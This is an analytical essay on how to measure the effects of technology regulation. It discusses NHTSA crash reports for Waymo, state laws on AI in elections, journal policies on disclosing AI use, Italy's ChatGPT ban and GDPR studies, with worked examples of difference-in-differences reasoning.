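| Human drivers' crashes in police records | 4.06 | TechSpot, on Teoh and colleagues |

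In the like-for-like comparison, Waymo's cars have a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, though comparing the first row with the third would suggest that they crash more often. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reported that the difference varies by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco.

The filings have other flaws, which Jang and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describe:

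- Companies fill in the same form differently. For a car with nobody aboard to drive it, Waymo writes that there was no driver, while Cruise, a former competitor, wrote that the driver was remote. A researcher who searches for "no driver" between 2021 and 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other.
- Tow-aways are a poor sign of severity. The automated vehicle alone was towed in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159, although the automated one is usually the stationary vehicle that someone else hit. Operators send a truck whenever a car can't carry on by itself.
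- A carmaker whose vehicles transmit detailed data learns of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. This mostly affects driver assistance, and it makes the better-informed company look more dangerous.
- Operators write the descriptions, and these leave things out. In 512 crashes the form named a police agency, but at least 237 of the descriptions didn't mention the police.

The absence of police matters because Teoh and colleagues used the descriptions to decide which crashes were serious enough to be reportable. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to similar crashes, and it classed 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. If Waymo's rate rose in proportion, it would be about 1.6 reportable crashes per million miles, still about 60% below the human rate. Human drivers also don't report some crashes to police,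 which would make the true gap larger.

The American data can show that one company's cars crash less than human drivers, which no AI incident database could, but not that the reporting order made the cars safer. Waymo may have improved its software for other reasons, and there are no comparable reports from before the order. The data collection may not continue, either. In its 2026 notice *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA asked for approval to collect the reports for another three years. In an April letter about the plan, IIHS (2026) called the order the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind.

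### What practitioners could add

People inside companies know of incidents that journalists never hear about, and a survey could cover them. Companies had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents themselves, and the researchers thought the database probably misses many cases that companies find and fix quietly.

In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues interviewed or exchanged written answers with 42 people who work on AI risk, then sent a questionnaire to 44, of whom 29 had taken part in the first stage. The questions covered how people keep track of AI harm and whether they wanted better methods. Nine in ten rated the project's aims as needed or greatly needed, which is unsurprising because most respondents had recently discussed the project with its designers. They didn't ask respondents how many incidents their own organisations had seen or kept private.

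The researchers write that respondents found it especially hard to know which harms were increasing. But on the printed scale, where 5 means "very easy", 23 of the 44 respondents chose 4 or 5 and 13 chose 1 or 2. Either the scale was printed in reverse or most respondents found the task easy.

A more useful survey would ask a random sample of companies how many times in the past year an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and how many of those cases anyone outside the company learned about. The answers would estimate the share of incidents that become public, which is the missing number in the worked example. If the share was 10% before a rule and 30% after it, a researcher could divide the 100 public incidents before the rule by 0.1 and the 240 after it by 0.3, and find that total incidents fell from 1,000 to 800.

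Mengesha and colleagues cite American surveys of the public from 2005 to 2017 which suggest that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to the government or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer complaints body. In 2025 the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI. If the same share of victims complained, there were about 92,000 victims, though people who lose their savings may complain more often than people who lose $20.

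Companies would be harder to survey than fraud victims, who at least know about their losses. A company that never checks its hiring software would truthfully report no incidents, while a careful one might report ten. The survey would therefore have to ask how each company looks for problems, and compare companies that look equally hard. Respondents would also need anonymity, and they may be freer to answer now than after Article 73 applies, when telling a pollster about an unreported serious incident may mean admitting that their employer broke the law.

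## Comparisons of places with and without a rule

Incident counts can rise because more people use AI, even if a rule works. Difference-in-differences allows for this by subtracting the change in places without the rule from the change in places with it.

Suppose AI-generated content makes up 6% of campaign material in states that are about to pass a law on it, and 9% a year later. In states without a law, the share rises from 5% to 8%. The estimated effect of the law is

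(9 − 6) − (8 − 5) = 0

The share of AI content rose by 3 points both in states with the law and in states without it, so the law seems to have made no difference. A campaign manager in a state with the law, who saw AI content grow by half, may well conclude that the law made things worse. If the share in the other states had instead risen from 5% to 10%, the law's estimated effect would be 3 minus 5, a reduction of 2 points, even though use still rose under the law.

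The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether the groups moved in parallel before the law. If AI content had been growing by 4 points a year in the states that later passed a law and by 3 points elsewhere, the first group would have been expected to reach 10%. A result of 9% would then suggest that the law removed 1 point, which the simple calculation misses. This check needs several rounds of earlier data, and passing it doesn't prove the assumption. Legislators may pass a law because they expect a surge in fake videos, and the two groups would then have diverged that year even without the law.

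### State laws on AI in elections

Between 2019 and 2025, 26 US states passed laws that ban certain AI content in elections or require a label on it. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, tested whether candidates in those states used less AI. They started with 12,977 candidates for federal, state and city offices from 2023 to 2025, and collected about 30,000 pieces of text from campaign websites, emails and posts on X, along with 104,562 images, nearly all from X.

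The researchers ran the text through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores each sample from 0 (no AI help) to 1 (fully AI-generated). An OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted the images into AI-generated and other. The two tools flagged 7.6% of the text and 6.1% of the images. The researchers combined the results into one score per candidate, roughly the share of the candidate's content that AI produced.

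The image detector is weak. The researchers tested it on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them labelled as AI-generated, and it agreed with the labels 78.3% of the time. Of all 340 images, 16.5% were AI images it missed and 5.2% were other images it wrongly flagged, so it missed about a third of the AI images and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the rest. At that rate, it would have flagged about 10% of the campaign images even if no candidate had used AI. It flagged fewer than that, so it must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of the campaign images, but nobody knows how many of its flags were right. With the test's error rates, a difference in AI use between two groups of candidates would appear only a little more than half as large as it really was.

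To estimate the effect of the laws, Gueorguieva and colleagues used a two-way fixed effects model, which extends difference-in-differences to many states and years. In simplified form:

score = state effect + year effect + β × (law in force) + other factors

The state effect accounts for things about a state that stay constant, such as its political culture. The year effect accounts for national changes, such as the spread of chatbots. The other factors include party, funding and whether the candidate already held the office. β (beta) is the remaining difference associated with having a law in force on election day.

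| Offices | Candidates | β | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,175 | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | 817 | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | 6,205 | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | 144 | 0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

The researchers call the overall estimate "essentially zero" and say that federal candidates under a law used "modestly less" AI content. Both descriptions are questionable. The federal estimate is −0.035, which means about 3.5 percentage points of a candidate's content, because the researchers transformed the scores with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which barely changes small numbers. The average score in 2024 was 0.062 in House races and 0.050 in Senate races, so a drop of 0.035 would be a large effect, removing roughly half of the AI content. The interval for the overall estimate runs from a drop that would remove nearly all AI content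 to a rise of more than a third. The study therefore found no measurable overall reduction, but it can't rule out a large one.

The federal result has a worse problem because it depends on very few candidates. The model gives each state its own effect, so its estimate of the laws' effect comes from states where candidates ran both before and after a law took effect. By the researchers' counts, 938 of the 956 federal candidates ran in November 2024, when all the federal candidates in a given state were under the same law. Only 18 ran in 2023 or 2025, in nine special elections for the House. The before-and-after comparison therefore has at most 18 candidates on one side, and fewer after leaving out states where the law didn't change between elections. The researchers got similar or larger estimates when they reran the federal model in other ways, but those runs included no additional elections.

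The timing of the laws is also a problem. One state legislated in 2019, three in 2023, 16 in 2024 and six in 2025. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026), a study of AI's demand for electricity, explains that a two-way fixed effects model uses places that already have a rule as a comparison group for places that adopt it later. Suppose a law cuts AI content by 1 point in its first year and by 3 points from its second year, once campaigns have learned about it. If a second state passes the law a year after the first, AI content there falls by 1 point relative to the national trend, while in the first state it falls by another 2. Subtracting the first state's change from the second's gives −1 − (−2) = +1, as if the law had increased AI content. Newer methods avoid this comparison, but Gueorguieva and colleagues used the older model. They also reported no check for parallel trends, and for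 most of the states that legislated in 2024 they had only one earlier year to check.

They dropped about 45% of candidates because they found no usable content for them, and they caution that their results are not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behavior. That caution is right, and it also applies to the federal races.

### What the laws cover and what the detectors count

Most of these laws apply only to "materially deceptive" content, such as a fake recording of an opponent, but the detectors also flag content such as a candidate's biography that a chatbot has edited. If 2% of AI content is deceptive and a law eliminates all of it, the AI share of campaign material falls from 6% to 5.88%. The uncertainty in the overall estimate is about 4 points in either direction, more than thirty times that change, so a completely successful law would appear to have no effect.

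The study also left out video, which may well include the most damaging fakes. Many of the laws apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election, and the researchers couldn't tell when a campaign had written the text on its website. These data would therefore not show the effect of a law that worked only on videos shortly before an election.

The researchers also looked for labels. They found a notice of AI-generated content on one campaign website, but no labels on 505 randomly chosen X posts with images that the detector had flagged. If one in a hundred such posts carried a label, the chance of finding none would be under 1%, so labels are very rare. Campaigns aren't necessarily breaking the law, since most of these images probably weren't deceptive and so needed no label. Candidates also have a reason to avoid labels, because in an experiment the researchers cite, voters who saw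 an AI disclosure rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy.

A survey of campaign staff could fill some of these gaps by asking whether they knew about their state's law and whether they had ever dropped or labelled a video because of it. Such a law is meant to make campaigns scrap some advertisements, and detectors can't find those because they are never released.

### Journals that ask authors to disclose AI

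He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, studied 5,114 highly ranked journals, about 70% of which had a policy on authors' use of AI by January 2025. They estimated how much AI-written text appeared in 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. The share rose steeply from 2023, and just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

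The title overstates the evidence. He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they treated a journal that adopted one in December 2024 as having had it all along. If many journals acted late, the two groups would have grown in parallel however well the policies worked. They acknowledge this, and add that papers take months to appear, so the effects of recent policies may not show yet.

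Advice and rules from elsewhere can also affect the journals without a rule. Two international bodies that advise journals on ethics told authors in 2023 to declare AI use, and authors may follow that advice even when a journal has no policy of its own. Authors also send rejected papers to other journals, with or without the AI-written sentences.

A more basic objection is that few of the policies try to curb AI writing. Only 27 of the journals ban it. Another 3,556 require disclosure, and nearly all of these allow authors to use AI for writing and editing. Their policies should be judged by whether authors disclose, and few do. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu could search, 76 disclosed using AI for writing. By early 2025 the rate had risen to 0.43%, or about one disclosure for every 40 papers that showed signs of AI use. The search would have missed authors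 who disclosed in a cover letter or a submission form, as a few journals ask, but that can't explain much of the gap.

About two thirds of the 76 papers were in journals with a policy. About 70% of all the journals have one, so disclosure may be no more common where journals require it. We would need to know how many of the searched papers each group of journals published to confirm this.

He and Bu suggest several reasons why people don't declare their use of AI. Authors may not know the policy, may not know how much AI help they must declare, or may fear that reviewers will think less of their work. Each reason would call for a different remedy. A reminder on the submission form would help authors who hadn't heard of the policy, but not those who fear the reviewers' judgment. An anonymous survey of authors could show, as the text of their papers can't, which reason matters most.

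### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Unlike the journal policies, Italy's ban on ChatGPT has an exact start date, 1 April 2023. The Italian data protection authority blocked the chatbot, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train it. The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Hardly anyone could have prepared for the sudden announcement, and neighbouring countries had no ban.

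Italian software developers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine, and some warned that the ban threatened the competitiveness of Italian firms. Economists could check these claims against data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records what each user does and when.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), published within three weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban, compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days, then recovered. The 50% figure comes from one measure, the chance that a developer released a new version of some software, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. The three other measures of activity showed no clear change, and users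 who had not listed an employer showed no clear change on any of the four. In eight independent tests at the 5% level, at least one would appear significant by chance about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%).

A year later the same two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and looked at the first four working days. They now found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, apart from a small fall in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two working days, perhaps because they no longer had to correct the chatbot's mistakes.

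In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) objected that a few days are too short to judge software work, which moves through cycles of design, coding and testing. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the four-week ban, during it, and for four weeks afterwards. Italian users' productivity fell by 6.4% when they lost access to ChatGPT. Novice developers depended on ChatGPT most for their productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found.

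| Study | Compared with Italy | Period after the ban began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Austria, France | 2 business days | Software releases down about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Austria, France, Spain | 4 business days | No systematic overall effect on experienced developers, more output from novices |
| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | 8 weeks, including 4 after the ban | Productivity down 6.4% during the ban |

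The longest study is probably the best guide to how much harm a month without ChatGPT did, but over a longer period, something else is more likely to have affected Italy and not France. The developers who complained were right that the ban disrupted some work. None of these estimates shows a lasting threat to Italian firms, but a one-month ban could hardly have produced one.

The ban was also easy to get around. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a rise in Google searches for software that hides a user's location and in the use of Tor, a network that does the same. Other AI tools remained available, including GitHub Copilot, which many programmers use to write code. The estimates therefore measure the effect of an easily evaded ban on one product, and they understate the harm that losing all such tools would have done. Researchers could learn how many developers switched tools and how many evaded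 the ban only by asking them.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that financial analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. In remarks published by WashU (2023), the news site of Washington University in St. Louis, Jeremy Bertomeu argued that regulators should weigh costs against benefits before acting, and that the data "demonstrate what can go wrong" when they don't.

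But these studies measured only the harm the ban did. The authority had acted to protect people's personal data, and within a month OpenAI's response satisfied it enough to lift the ban. Whether the ban was worth a few weeks of lower output depends on how much better OpenAI then treated Italians' data, which none of the economists measured.

### What the GDPR did to websites

There is much more economic research on the GDPR, and it has the same imbalance. *Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) used records from Adobe's website analytics service for 1,084 online firms. After the GDPR's enforcement deadline in May 2018, recorded page views and revenue from EU users both fell by 12%. The paper compared the same websites in 2018 and 2017, which assumes that 2018 would otherwise have followed the seasonal pattern of 2017.

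Some of those visitors were still using the sites, but Adobe's records leave out people who refuse tracking, as the GDPR allows. If a site's real traffic falls by 3%, from 100,000 page views to 97,000, and people who refuse tracking account for 9% of the rest, Adobe records about 88,000, a fall of 12%. Goldberg and colleagues tried to separate lost traffic from unrecorded traffic, and estimated that the real fall was at least about 0.5%. In the example, a marketing manager who looked only at the firm's own dashboard could sincerely tell a pollster that the GDPR had reduced the firm's traffic by 12%.

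*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage Behavior* (Miller, Schmitt and Skiera, 2024) covers 6,286 websites. It estimates that weekly visits were 4.88% lower three months after the GDPR took effect than they would otherwise have been, and 10.02% lower after 18 months. The comparison group was visits by people outside the EU to websites outside the EU. Few of those sites closely resembled an EU site, so the study used generalized synthetic control, a statistical method that combines many of them into an artificial comparison for each EU site, matched to it before the GDPR took effect.

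Miller and colleagues' traffic figures are estimates by the company SimilarWeb, which combines several sources, including a panel of users whose browsing it can see. In *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a review of the GDPR literature, Johnson (2023) doubted whether such data properly account for people who refuse tracking. Miller and colleagues replied that SimilarWeb's figures did not differ significantly from complete data where they could compare the two. Johnson, who co-wrote the Adobe study, has a stake in this dispute. A fall in traffic that keeps growing for 18 months could reflect users slowly changing their habits, or some other difference between Europe and the rest of the world in 2019.

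The change in visits also varied widely around the average. About a quarter of the websites had more visits 18 months after the deadline. The smallest tenth of sites lost 21% of their visits, while the largest tenth lost 9%. The founder of a small online shop and the compliance officer of a large retailer could therefore give opposite accounts of the GDPR in a survey and both be right about their own firms.

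### No clean comparison, uneven compliance

Johnson's review explains why the GDPR is hard to evaluate. Difference-in-differences assumes that the rule doesn't affect the comparison group, but the GDPR covers foreign firms that target EU residents, and some multinationals changed their practices everywhere. If the GDPR cut tracking by 20% at European firms and by 8% at American ones, comparing the two would show an effect of only 12 percentage points.

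Spillovers can also exaggerate a rule's estimated effect. Jia and colleagues, whose work Johnson reviews, found that the number of investment deals in EU technology start-ups fell by 26% after the GDPR's deadline, relative to the United States. Some investors may have moved their money to the United States. Suppose each side starts with 100 deals, and the GDPR stops ten European deals and sends another five to the United States. Europe then has 85 deals and the United States has 105, so the estimated loss is 20 deals, although Europe lost 15 and only ten of those disappeared altogether.

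Uneven compliance makes the results hard to interpret. A duty that cuts data collection by 20% at firms that obey it will cut the average by only 8% if 40% of firms obey. The 8% is a fair estimate of what the rule achieved, but not of what it could achieve with better enforcement. Johnson notes that websites cut their use of outside tracking companies around the deadline and were back to earlier levels within months, while regulators did not fine the industry until the end of 2020. Many firms weren't following the rule, judging by the data protection officers who told noyb that an inspector would find violations at an average company. Someone who compared only 2017 with 2019 might miss this and conclude that the rule had been pointless.

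Harm to firms is also easier to measure than gains in privacy. Lost visits and revenue appear in records firms already keep. A gain in privacy is often something that doesn't happen, such as a leak of data that a firm no longer stores. A count of data breaches has the same problem as a count of AI incidents, because the GDPR requires firms to report breaches. Johnson concedes that researchers have "perhaps neglected" the law's intended effects.

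One exception shows how much depends on the label a researcher gives a result. Demirer and colleagues, also in Johnson's review, found that in the GDPR's second year EU firms stored 26% less data in Microsoft's cloud than they would have if they had followed the trend among American firms. As Johnson says, this is a success for a law that tells firms to keep no more personal data than they need. An economist interested in innovation could report the same reduction as a harm.

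Surveys can help estimate the value of privacy, which comparisons of traffic can't measure. Before the GDPR took effect, Sobolewski and Paliński asked Polish university students to choose between packages of data rights at different prices, and estimated that four of the new rights were worth €6.50 per person per month. Students' hypothetical choices are a weak basis for valuing a law, but they provide some evidence about its benefits, while the burden surveys that the European Commission relied on covered costs.

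### Why nothing changed, and when

A study can estimate that a rule had zero effect because nobody has heard of the rule, because everybody ignores it, or because it asks for what firms were already doing. The rule may also work on something the researcher didn't measure, as with the election laws. Regulators would publicize a rule that nobody has heard of and send inspectors to enforce one that everybody ignores. A rule that firms already met may be harmless or a waste of paperwork. Practitioners often know which explanation is right because they were there when their employer decided what to do. They may shade their answers, since few people like to admit that they ignored a law, but they have little to lose by saying that their firm already met it.

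Practitioners also know when their firm changed, which matters because the methods in this section assume that nobody acted before the start date. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which studies how the coding tool GitHub Copilot affects employment, assumes that firms do not adjust their staffing ahead of a contract review. The assumption that nobody acts early often fails for regulation because legislators announce rules years in advance. The EU, for example, passed the GDPR in April 2016 and gave firms until May 2018 to comply.

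Suppose a legislature passes a rule against biased hiring when men's interview rate is 10 percentage points higher than women's. Firms start repairing their software at once, which narrows the gap to 7 points by the day the rule takes effect and to 6 points a year later. In a similar place without the rule, the gap stays at 10. The rule has narrowed the gap by 4 points, but a researcher whose data begin just before the rule takes effect will find a reduction of 1 point and may call the rule a failure.

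Something like this may have happened in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using AI hiring tools because of the law, even though the city wasn't enforcing it. An employer that dropped its software in the spring of 2023, before the law applied, would look the same in later data as one that had never used any, and only its own staff could report the earlier use.

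The same problem is already arising with the EU's AI Act, because some firms prepared for the duties on hiring software before the EU postponed them to December 2027. If researchers start collecting data in 2027, their "before" figures will include changes those firms made because of the Act. Researchers could avoid much of this by asking a random sample of firms now which hiring tools they use, which they have changed or dropped since the Act was passed in 2024, and the month of each change. Most firms could check their answers against invoices and contracts.
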